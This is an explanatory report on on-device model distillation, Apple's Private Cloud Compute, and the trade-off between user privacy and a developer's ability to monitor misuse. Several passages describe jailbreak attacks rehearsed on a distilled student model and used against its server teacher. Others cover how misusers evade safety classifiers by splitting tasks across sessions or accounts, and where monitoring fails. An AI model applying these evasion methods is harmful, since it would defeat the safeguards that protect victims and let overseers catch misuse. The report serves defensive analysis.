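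Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from one of them. That may be part of the reason, but the attack also worked about 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, which Vicuna had not learned from. All these models are old, and a server can add filters that the distilled model doesn't have.

Attackers can already develop attacks on open-weight models, so the relevant risk is how much better their attacks would work on the server model if they developed them on the student instead. A developer can measure this before launch by using the same method to develop attacks on the student and on an open-weight model of similar size, then trying both sets on the server model. If the student's attacks work no better, releasing it adds little risk of this kind.

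Components shared between the device and the server may expose the larger model more than shared training does. Simon's measurements show that Apple's device software includes two safety models of 300 million parameters each, separate from the main model, and system logs mention a list of forbidden output tokens. Simon's findings do not show that Apple uses the same filters on its servers, but a company that used the same filters in both places would let attackers practise on an exact copy of the server's filters. Using different filters on the server avoids this, as does keeping the server's system prompts and lists of blocked terms out of the device software.

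### Copying through a public interface

Even without a device model, attackers can query a server-side model directly and distill it without the owner's permission. Zhao and colleagues describe three stages: attackers write prompts that cover the abilities they want, save the answers, and train a model on them.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had distilled Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, using methods that hid where the requests came from.

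If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens at an assumed price of $15 per million, 16 million exchanges would cost $240,000. DeepSeek's student models needed only a twentieth as many examples. A company that wants the teacher's abilities would get much better value from querying the teacher than from extracting a student from a phone, because it could use the teacher's full abilities on any subject instead of being limited to what the developer trained into the student.

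An interface can even reveal a little about the teacher's weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, through interface features that exposed information about token probabilities. According to Zhao and colleagues, recovering all the weights of a model with billions of parameters this way remains impractical.

To detect distillation, the owner of a server can look for groups of accounts that behave alike, although Zhao and colleagues warn that newer methods need fewer questions and are harder to notice. Someone who distils from an extracted student leaves no such trail and sees everything the student writes, including any reasoning. Some developers show users only a summary of a server model's reasoning, partly to make copying harder. A student trained on the full reasoning traces will tend to write out similar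 reasoning, so shipping it could undo that precaution.

An attacker could also use an extracted student as the starting point for copying its teacher. The student already partly imitates the teacher, so it might need fewer additional examples. A good open-weight model would often be a better starting point, because it is easier to train and may be larger.

### What Apple has said about Gemini

Apple's device models draw on Google's Gemini, but press reports disagree about how much. In a joint statement in January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple said the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". At the launch in June, Apple called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Its technical post lists synthetic data among the training material but does not name Gemini as a source.

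Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, was more specific in a talk to journalists that week. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), he said that four of the five models, including both device models, were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", meaning that Apple trained them partly on Gemini's outputs.

The headline's "none" came from Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, who was answering a different question. He told the journalists that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, none of the Gemini app's code and no Google Search. A company can train on a model's outputs without running that model in its products, so the two executives do not contradict each other.

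Reporters drew the line in different places:

- AppleInsider (2026) wrote that Apple built the models with Gemini's help, "through distillation and training", and that they contain no Google code.
- Saleem (2026), in *Apple Removes The Fog*, described the cloud model as distilled from Gemini and the larger device model as entirely designed by Apple.
- The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* noted that some coverage had Apple's models "distilled from Gemini" and some had them free of Google technology, and placed the truth in between.

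Saleem's description can be correct about the design, since a company can design a model itself and still train it on another model's outputs. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Subramanya as calling the models "distillation-based", a widely repeated phrase, but in MacRumors' report those are the journalist's words.

Apple hasn't explained which outputs it used, how many, or whether they were written answers or probabilities. The word "refined" suggests a late stage of training. Apple promised a technical report for later in the summer, but at the end of October Simon still had no model card from Apple and had to assemble one from outside measurements. Those measurements showed one trace of Google, a tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) that matches the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. A shared vocabulary would make it easier to match a Google model's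 probabilities, but it doesn't prove that Apple did so, because Google publishes that tokenizer and anyone can adopt it.

Apple's results also don't show how much Gemini contributed. Human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to its predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and preferred the predecessor on 23.3%, but Apple had also scaled up the initial training and expanded the later stages.

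If someone extracted Apple's larger device model, Google would lose little. Saleem reports that Apple licensed a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.2 TB at 8 bits per parameter. Simon found that the device model's main file is 4.95 GB. Whoever extracted it would get the skills Apple chose to pass on to it, and at least one free model is better at mathematics.

Apple's server models may be more exposed than Gemini. Apple says in its post that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but doesn't specify whether they shared weights or only data and methods. If they shared weights, hidden traits and rehearsed attacks could pass more easily between Apple's phone and server models than between either of them and Gemini. Apple can check this with the attack comparison described above, but outsiders can't tell from what it has published.

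## Keeping the large model on a server without reading the user's request

Distillation transfers only some of a large model's skill to a phone, so requests that need the rest have to go to a server. A server keeps the weights away from users, but its operator can normally read their requests. Confidential inference means running a model on a server in a way that prevents the operator from reading them. Apple's system for this, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device. It is the main alternative to shipping a large model, because it is meant to provide the privacy of running a model locally without releasing the weights.

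End-to-end encryption works for a messaging service because its servers only pass messages along, but a server running a language model has to compute on the words. Homomorphic encryption would let the server do this while the text stays encrypted. However, in *PCC*, a review written the week of Apple's June 2024 announcement, Trail of Bits judged it too slow for models of this size. The server therefore has to decrypt the request, and the designer has to control what happens to it afterwards.

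Most cloud services address privacy by promising not to keep users' data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how such promises fail. A new version of the software may add logging that nobody outside the company can detect. The equipment that distributes requests among servers may record thousands of them while engineers look for a fault. An administrator trying to fix an outage may accidentally copy user data.

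### Apple's five requirements

Apple designed PCC to meet five requirements:

1. **Stateless computation.** A server uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits protect the data, and they don't depend on outside equipment such as load balancers.
3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's own engineers have no way around the protections, even in an emergency.
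4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the whole system.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the working servers run the same software.

The last requirement depends on attestation. When a PCC server, or node, starts up, its hardware computes a digest of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware then signs a statement containing the digest, using a key that is meant never to leave the chip. A phone can check the signature and the digest before it sends anything.

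### The path of one request

Suppose that a user asks the Mail app to summarise a long email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart Apple's device software and confirmed that this task goes to PCC. Their account and Apple's give the following steps:

1. The device proves to an identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of single-use tokens, which it stores for later.
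2. When the user asks for the summary, the device builds a request from the text, the name of the model and some settings. The part that stays readable for routing leaves out the user's identity.
3. A load balancer proposes a small group of nodes. The device checks each node's attestation and looks for its software in a public log, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't remove them unnoticed.
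4. The device encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can open it, and attaches a single-use token.
5. A relay run by another company forwards the request. The relay can see the device's internet address but not the contents, and Apple's equipment never sees the address.
6. A gateway checks the token. A node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
7. The node deletes the request. If anything remains on its disk, it becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the node doesn't keep the disk's encryption key.

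The tokens have to show that the device is entitled to use the service without showing whose device it is. Apple does this with blind signatures. As Cloudflare explains for a related system, the device sends a masked version of the token, the issuer signs it, and the device removes the mask.

In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The device chooses a token m and a random number r:

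device sends: m × r^e mod N

issuer returns: (m × r^e)^d = m^d × r mod N

device divides by r and keeps: m^d mod N

The result is a valid signature on m, although the issuer never saw m. With toy values of N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a device with token 5 and random number 2 sends 7 and gets back 28. Dividing by 2 gives the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the token, when divided by 33. When the device later presents 5 and 14, the issuer can't connect them with the 7 and 28 it handled before. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

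The blind signature and the relay hide who sent a request but not what it contains. Trail of Bits points out that nobody can reliably filter personal details out of the text, so a recipient's name in an email is still readable when the node decrypts it.

### Two secrets, with different protections

PCC hides the user's request from the operator and the weights from the user. Hiding the request requires all the machinery above, but Apple hides the weights just by never sending them out, a protection that any server-side model has.

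Confidential hardware gives the weights extra protection when a model's owner rents someone else's machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that this hardware lets a company run a model at a cloud provider while shielding both the model and its users' conversations. This matters to Apple, which has begun running its models in Google's data centres.

Non-targetability does not protect the weights. A compromised node receives only a small share of users' requests, but the nodes that serve a model must together hold all of its weights. The weights are protected because an attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre, or its supply chain, to reach a node.

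PCC's usage limits also slow down anyone trying to distil the model from its answers. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token, and a second check sometimes suspended a token for a month or two after 400 consecutive requests in a day. At 1,000 requests a day, collecting 800,000 examples with one token, the number DeepSeek used to train its student models, would take more than two years. Using several devices would shorten this, and users' anonymity makes such collection, like other misuse, harder for Apple to notice.

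### What outside researchers can inspect

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, researchers can download the compiled software for each release and read the source code of some important parts. They can also run the node software on a Mac in a Virtual Research Environment, where they can change it and watch how it behaves. Apple supplies "demonstration models" for running requests in that environment.

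Apple appears to withhold the production weights. Its original promise to publish software listed the operating system, applications and "all relevant executables", but not weights. Dittmar and colleagues state that the underlying models are not openly accessible, and they had to send thousands of questions to the live service to benchmark one.

Withholding the weights protects Apple's second secret, and for a simple task researchers lose little without them. Weights can't open a network connection or save a file by themselves, so a researcher who studies the surrounding code can see where data might go. This is harder with agents, because when a model decides which tools to call and what to send them, its weights influence what leaves the node. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) therefore includes weights and tool calls in what a reviewer has to examine.

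Researchers also can't reproduce the program Apple runs by compiling its published source code. They have to work from the compiled software, which lacks the names that would make it easier to read.

Even so, outside inspection has found real problems. Dittmar and colleagues changed the tokens stored on their own devices and watched how the service responded:

| What Apple's design calls for | What happened in the tests |
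|---|---|
| A single-use token works once | The same token worked two to five times |
| The service checks that a single-use token came from the accompanying long-lived one | Tokens taken from another Mac worked |
| The node checks the signature on the long-lived token | A token with its signature blanked out worked |

These faults mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, but another finding affects privacy. Each single-use token comes with a value that can link it to the device's long-lived token, and so reveal which requests came from the same device. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple reduces this risk by giving everything needed to make the link only to the node that processes the request. They also found that answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This doesn't prove that the service deletes them, because a service that stored requests and never used them would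 behave the same way.

In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a more serious flaw, which a researcher had found through the Virtual Research Environment. The flaw was in the software that sets up a node when it starts, and it could have undermined the node's privacy guarantees. The researcher received $150,000. The discovery supports publishing the software, but attestation alone would not have protected users, because a node running the flawed release would have passed the check.

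Researchers working on a Mac can't inspect the physical nodes, but Apple commissions an independent audit of its process for provisioning them.

### The expansion to Google Cloud

Until 2026 PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In June of that year, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and the use of tools by agents, would run on NVIDIA graphics chips in Google's data centres. The new system combines parts from four companies:

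| Part | Supplier | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell graphics chips with Confidential Computing | NVIDIA | Run the model in isolation and attest to their own state |
| Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) | Intel | Isolate the software on the main processor from the rest of the machine |
| Titan chip | Google | Checks the machine's hardware and start-up software |
| PCC software | Apple | Handles the request; Apple devices accept only versions that Apple has approved |

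NVIDIA says that its layer also encrypts data as it moves between components. The connection between the main processor and the graphics chips would otherwise be a weak point. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that the protection covers this whole path.

Apple added safeguards to these parts. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, so a machine slipped in by an attacker would not be on the list. For any component that could leak user data, attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so someone who stole one company's signing keys still could not pass off a fake machine as genuine.

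The third safeguard covers the host software, which manages the machine on which the protected software runs. Confidential computing usually treats the host as potentially hostile and relies on the processor to keep it out. But a hostile host can sometimes infer secrets from indirect evidence such as timing, which is called a side-channel attack. Apple therefore attests and publishes the host software too, and closes it to administrators. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla add that Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. An attacker would then have to break into the host before trying a side-channel attack.

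Adding suppliers also adds risk. Husain and Nguyen note that users now have to rely on more vendors, more firmware and longer supply chains. Two roots of trust protect against a forged attestation, but a bug in one company's genuine component could still leak data.

These protections may not all be working yet. Apple said in June that it would phase them in during a summer preview. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* reported in July that the phase-in was still under way and that Apple's own nodes would keep running alongside Google's. Apple has since updated its Security Guide, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents. In November, Husain and Nguyen still based their description of the Google system on the June announcement. Apple does not seem to have confirmed publicly that the phase-in is complete, so the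 June list is best treated as a design until it does.

InfoQ also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data in a case that Apple would have fought. If the design works, Google can't read the requests and could hand over very little. An order to help tamper with the machines would be a harder test of the design. Apple has not disclosed which of Google's regions it uses, so outsiders can't tell which governments could issue such an order.

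### Rival services and what their users have to trust

Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models in the cloud for features on devices such as Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes many of the same parts as Apple's system: anonymous tokens, third-party relays, encryption to attested servers and no administrative access to user data. The CPUs use AMD's protected environments, and the models run on Google's own AI chips, which it has hardened to give similar protection.

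The main difference is that in Google's design, the user's device relies on Google to vouch for the machines that run the model. The device verifies a front-end server, which passes the request only to servers that Google's internal system has approved. Google also publishes only digests of the server software, which let someone confirm that two copies of a program are identical but don't show what the program does.

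At first, the public depended on outside auditors for that. The security firm NCC Group assessed the system for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). Google said at launch that it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the code.

Meta announced a third system, Private Processing, in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. It runs models on protected AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips and uses a relay to hide users' IP addresses. An outside company keeps the log of approved software, which makes it harder for Meta to alter the log on its own. Users still have to trust Meta to write safe software and the chip makers to isolate it.

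Developers without their own data centres can rent something similar. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists production services from smaller companies, such as NEAR AI and Tinfoil, and a preview service from Microsoft's Azure. In Azure's version, a public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

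Apple and Google are both moving away from strict statelessness. According to Google's 2025 paper, the system discards user data at the end of a session. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) introduced a persistent memory. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this memory as a way to give assistants continuity across devices. According to ConductAtlas, Apple's updated Security Guide lists an agent that keeps "bounded cross-request state" during a conversation. Memory makes an assistant more useful, but storing data gives an attacker more time to reach it, and the data's safety depends on who holds the encryption keys.

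### What attestation can't prove

Attestation identifies a program, but someone still has to find out what the program does. Husain and Nguyen built an experiment around this problem, focusing on Apple Reference Image, a feature introduced in September 2026 to prove that a photograph came from an iPhone's camera. The phone sends the raw image to PCC, where a node has to read it to produce the finished picture.

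Husain and Nguyen set up two small servers that imitated this process. One developed each photograph and kept nothing. The other also took the first step towards training a neural network on it and saved part of the result. Both programs were in the approved log. Across 27 photographs, both servers passed the same checks and returned identical files.

The saved data looked like a by-product of training but amounted to a copy of the picture. A neuron multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results together and adds a number called the bias, b. To train it, the computer calculates how much the error L would change if each of these numbers changed:

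∂L/∂w_i = g × x_i and ∂L/∂b = g

Here g is how much the error changes with the neuron's total. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives x_i, the brightness of one pixel. If g is 0.5 and the pixel's brightness is 0.8, the server saves 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Husain and Nguyen used this method to recover a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photograph, almost perfectly, from about 48 KB of saved data.

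The experiment proves that a server can return a valid attestation and a correct answer while secretly copying photographs. Husain and Nguyen make clear that this is weak evidence about Apple, because they did not test PCC and do not claim that Apple trains on these photographs. PCC nodes also have no general logging system and lose their stored data at every restart. To copy photographs, Apple would have to sign a release containing the copying code, enter it in the public log and publish it for researchers to study.

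Apple can publish a release up to 90 days after entering it in the log. Until then, researchers know that the release exists but not what it does, so a release containing dishonest code could run for weeks before anyone had a chance to find that code.

Apple also controls most of the chain. It approves the software, certifies its own nodes and writes the iPhone software that checks them. Trail of Bits concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple's best answer is that cheating would leave permanent evidence in the log. That would strongly deter a company whose reputation depends on privacy, but it would not prevent a first offence. Running the model locally would also do little for someone who distrusts Apple completely, since Apple writes the operating system the model would run on.

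### Physical attacks

In autumn 2025, several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors by tampering with the connection to memory. One team, in an attack called TEE.fail, used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to obtain attestation keys, which can make a compromised machine look genuine. The team also used the keys to undermine NVIDIA's protection. Intel and AMD replied that their technology is not designed to stop physical attacks.

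These findings are relevant to PCC's expansion, which uses Intel's and NVIDIA's technology. The hardware ledger and the second root of trust should stop an attacker from using stolen keys to add a fake machine. They help less if the attacker tampers with a real machine already in the ledger. Preventing that depends on guards, seals and inspections. For its own nodes, Apple photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process.

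Apple's 2024 design also assumes that some physical attacks will succeed, and tries to limit what they yield. Suppose that the system has 10,000 equally busy nodes and an attacker controls one of them. A user who makes 20 requests a day makes 7,300 a year, and the attacker would see an average of 0.73 of them:

7,300 / 10,000 = 0.73

The compromised node has about a 52% chance of seeing at least one of the person's 7,300 requests. An attacker who could direct a chosen person's requests to that node would see all of them. The design therefore works well for protecting a journalist or politician whom somebody wants to follow. It protects users as a group less well, because a compromised node can still read every request that reaches it, and some of those requests will name the people involved.

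### Server cost and the need for a connection

Confidential inference adds to the server bill. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma model in the earlier example would cost $41.6 million a year to serve to 100 million devices. Assuming the protections reduced each server's output by 8%, the same work would cost $45.2 million. The operator also has to pay for relays, hardware inspections, published software and rewards for researchers. A large company can spread these costs over many users, while a small developer would probably do better to rent a confidential service than to build one.

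A confidential server also needs a connection, so many products will use a local model as well, and users may not know which one is handling their data. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's software chose between the device and PCC without telling the user, and offered no setting to use only local models. It proofread text on the device but sent emails to the server to be summarised. Apple keeps a record on the device of what it sent to PCC, and Google shows Private AI Compute requests in a Pixel phone's network log. Users can check these records only after the data has been sent, which is too late for someone who wants certain text never to leave the phone.

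## What is lost and gained when the developer cannot see how a model is used

Running a model locally or with confidential inference keeps the developer from seeing the user's words. That protects the user, but it also stops the developer from noticing when someone uses the model to defraud or spy on other people. How good a trade this is depends mostly on what the model can do.

### The argument for never collecting conversations

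Thieves can't steal a conversation from a company that never had it, and a court can't order the company to hand it over. This matters even if people trust the developer, because a company can write an honest privacy policy and later have to break it.

In 2025, The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all of its output logs. OpenAI argued in a formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that no evidence justified so broad an order. The order covered even chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect business customers with a zero-data-retention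 agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers. The developer of a local model would likewise have no prompts or answers to preserve from any user.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though in October it was still holding some data from the preceding months. By then the publishers were also seeking a random sample of 20 million older conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to find and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers, but Wang refused. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The conversations were anonymised, and Stein found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy,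 according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI had already kept the 20 million conversations before the preservation order, which came six months after the last of them. Anonymising them helps, but people write about their own illnesses, jobs and families, and such details can identify a person without a name.

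OpenAI now faces complaints about both deleting logs and sharing chats. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish it for deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In September two users alleged that people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the publishers also allege OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats and used it internally to measure copyright infringement. If so, OpenAI used those chats in a way that few users would have expected.

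Hosts also expose conversations through carelessness or deception. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. One customer, an engineer, had included internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies, and had no way of knowing that these would reach Anthropic.

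A thief or the police may get hold of a device and the conversations stored on it, but they have to go after one person at a time. A single court order or break-in at a company that hosts a model can expose the conversations of millions of people.

### The argument for being able to look

The best reason for a developer to keep some view of how people use its model is that some users cheat or attack others. Users can decide how much privacy they want for themselves, but their victims had no say in that decision. The developers' own threat reports show that such victims exist.

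Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones involved in scams, hacking and covert political campaigns. Google (2026) has also disabled accounts linked to misuse, and reported frequent attempts to copy its models using their answers.

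Investigators often learn more from a pattern than from any single request. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that advertised human matches. These personas talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges to users. In another case, engineers in Yemen split their work on rocket guidance software across many sessions so that no single session revealed the software's purpose. After a rocket test firing apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

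A host that finds such a pattern can suspend the accounts, warn other companies and add a filter for all users. It can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its flawed update to GPT-4o.

The threat reports are weaker evidence of how much harm monitoring prevents. They cover only the misuse that companies caught, and the companies have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Detection often came late. One activist used stolen access keys for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. After Anthropic banned a platform that served virologists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, the operator returned within days.

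Monitoring also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What would have been visible with a local model

If these people had run the model on their own machines, the developer would have seen none of this, but others would still have seen some of it. For example, the investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) started with a lead from WhatsApp. The table compares that case with three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

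| Misuse | What alerted the developer | What outsiders could see anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodian scam network | A lead from WhatsApp | Messages to victims |
| Pro-Russian propaganda on Central African radio | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | The broadcasts |
| Smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | A user's requests to ChatGPT | Posts and hashtags, most with hardly any views |
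| Grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus | A classifier that blocked the request | Little before the research appeared |
| Rocket guidance software in Yemen | An internal investigation | A test firing, or recovered parts |

Scams and propaganda have to reach the public, so other companies and journalists can find them wherever the model runs. Attacks on computer networks also leave traces with the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of such break-ins and on activity within Gemini. In May 2026 Google reported finding an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. It believed someone had developed the attack with AI, and it may have found it in time to prevent its wide use. Running a model locally hides much more when the harmful work stays private until it is finished, as with weapons and viruses.

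Monitoring also drives some people to models that nobody monitors. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign against Takaichi, which apparently went ahead without it. The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, described colleagues running DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. But OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the same user came back to have a progress report edited. People who can run a local model sometimes use a hosted one anyway, and the host can learn a good deal from their use of it. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two more Chinese operations that had chosen ChatGPT even though they had alternatives.

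### What a confidential server restores

Moving a model from phones to a confidential server protects the weights and lets the developer repair or withdraw the model for everyone, but the developer still can't monitor how people use it. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, only records and measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave a node, and several layers of review check that they contain no user data. If WhatsApp told Apple about a scam, Apple's staff could not search past requests for signs of it.

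A developer that hosts its model sees more of how it is used than one that ships the weights, but still not everything. According to Anthropic, the virologists' platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its customers were asking, and they continued to reach Claude through such services after the ban. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says stored logs let a developer find patterns that automatic checks missed and see where those checks fail. It also acknowledges that many users don't want anyone to keep their conversations.

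Four designs try to recover some oversight without letting staff read everything.

| Design | What it detects | What the developer learns | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the protected server | Text that looks dangerous by itself | Nothing, if it only blocks | The developer, by changing the server software |
| Aggregate statistics | Changes in common behaviour | Approximate totals | The developer, or the device's owner if the device does the counting |
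| Anonymous rate limits | Heavy use from one device | That some device reached its limit | The developer |
| Check on the device | Whatever the check recognises | Nothing or a full report, depending on the design | Whoever controls the device |

### Classifiers inside the protected server

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here safe and dangerous. It can run on a confidential server after the request is decrypted, block a dangerous answer and keep no record. A probe is a kind of classifier that needs less computation. It checks the model's internal calculations for warning signs, and can sometimes find them when the text looks harmless.

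Mistakes are the main difficulty. Suppose that 100 million devices send 20 requests a day each, and that one request in a million is dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce:

correct alarms: 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900 a day

false alarms: about 2 billion × 0.001 = 2 million a day

Fewer than one in a thousand of the classifier's alarms would be correct. Staff can read a sample of flagged requests on an ordinary server and adjust the classifier, but on a confidential server they have to rely on invented examples or on users who volunteer their blocked conversations.

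The Frontier Model Forum also warns that people can get past some classifiers by dividing a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. The engineers in Yemen divided their task into steps. A classifier on a server could examine a longer history of requests, but the server would have to store that history.

### Aggregate statistics

A developer can also collect totals without learning about individuals. In one method, each device records whether its classifier flagged anything that day, then reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A single report proves little about the person who sent it. If m of a million devices had a flag, the expected number of positive reports is:

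0.75m + 0.25 × (1,000,000 − m) = 250,000 + 0.5m

The developer subtracts 250,000 from the number received and doubles the result to estimate m. The standard error is about 870 devices, so the developer could detect a trick that 50,000 people are using, but not one used by 100. A protected server can give a more accurate estimate by counting exactly and adding a little noise to the total. Either way, the developer might learn that misuse has risen and release a better filter, but it would not know which users to suspend.

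### Anonymous rate limits

PCC's anonymous tokens also cap heavy use, at about 1,000 requests a day in Dittmar and colleagues' tests. Such a limit would not have stopped the copying of Claude that Anthropic describes:

| Company | Exchanges per day | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 at most |
| Zhipu | 77,000 | 273 | 282 |
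| Moonshot | Almost 30,000 | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 |

A limit tied to real hardware would still make copying more expensive. At 1,000 requests per device, Alibaba would have needed 3,000 devices, or $1.5 million of hardware at an assumed $500 each. The dating-app studio, whose invented personas sent about 170,000 messages a day, would have needed about 170. A large operation could afford either, and rate limits don't prevent misuse that takes few requests. For example, one Claude user drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour.

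Cryptographers have also designed credentials that a service can block without learning who holds them. The user proves mathematically that their credential was not used for any request on a blocklist. This would let a confidential server exclude a repeat offender, but the proof takes longer as the list grows. If a classifier decides who goes on the list, a wrongly excluded user may have no one to appeal to, since nobody can read the request.

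### Checks on the device

A filter shipped with a local model restrains only the people who leave it in place. A stronger proposal, known as client-side scanning, is for the device to report what it finds.

Apple came closest to doing this on a large scale. In August 2021 it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photographs on their way to its iCloud storage:

1. The phone would use a model called NeuralHash to compute a fingerprint of each photograph, which should stay the same if someone resized the picture.
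2. It would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known images, without learning the result.
3. It would upload the photograph with an encrypted voucher.
4. After about 30 matches, Apple could open the matching vouchers, and staff would check them before reporting the user.

The threshold was enforced by mathematics rather than policy. Each matching voucher carried one point on a secret curve, and the decryption key was the height at which the curve crossed the vertical axis. With a threshold of two, the curve would be a straight line. The point (2, 13) alone is consistent with any key, but adding (5, 22) fixes the line as y = 7 + 3x and the key as 7. Apple's curve would have needed about 30 points.

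Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security specialists argued against such systems in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They objected that the scanning searches everyone's device without suspicion of a crime. The technology can look for anything on its list, so a government could demand that the company add political material, and users could not tell. Because the scanner is on the device, attackers can also study it and learn to evade it or make innocent files trigger it. Supporters made the serious reply that the images record terrible crimes and that Apple planned to examine only photographs bound for its own servers. Other companies already scanned such uploads in full.

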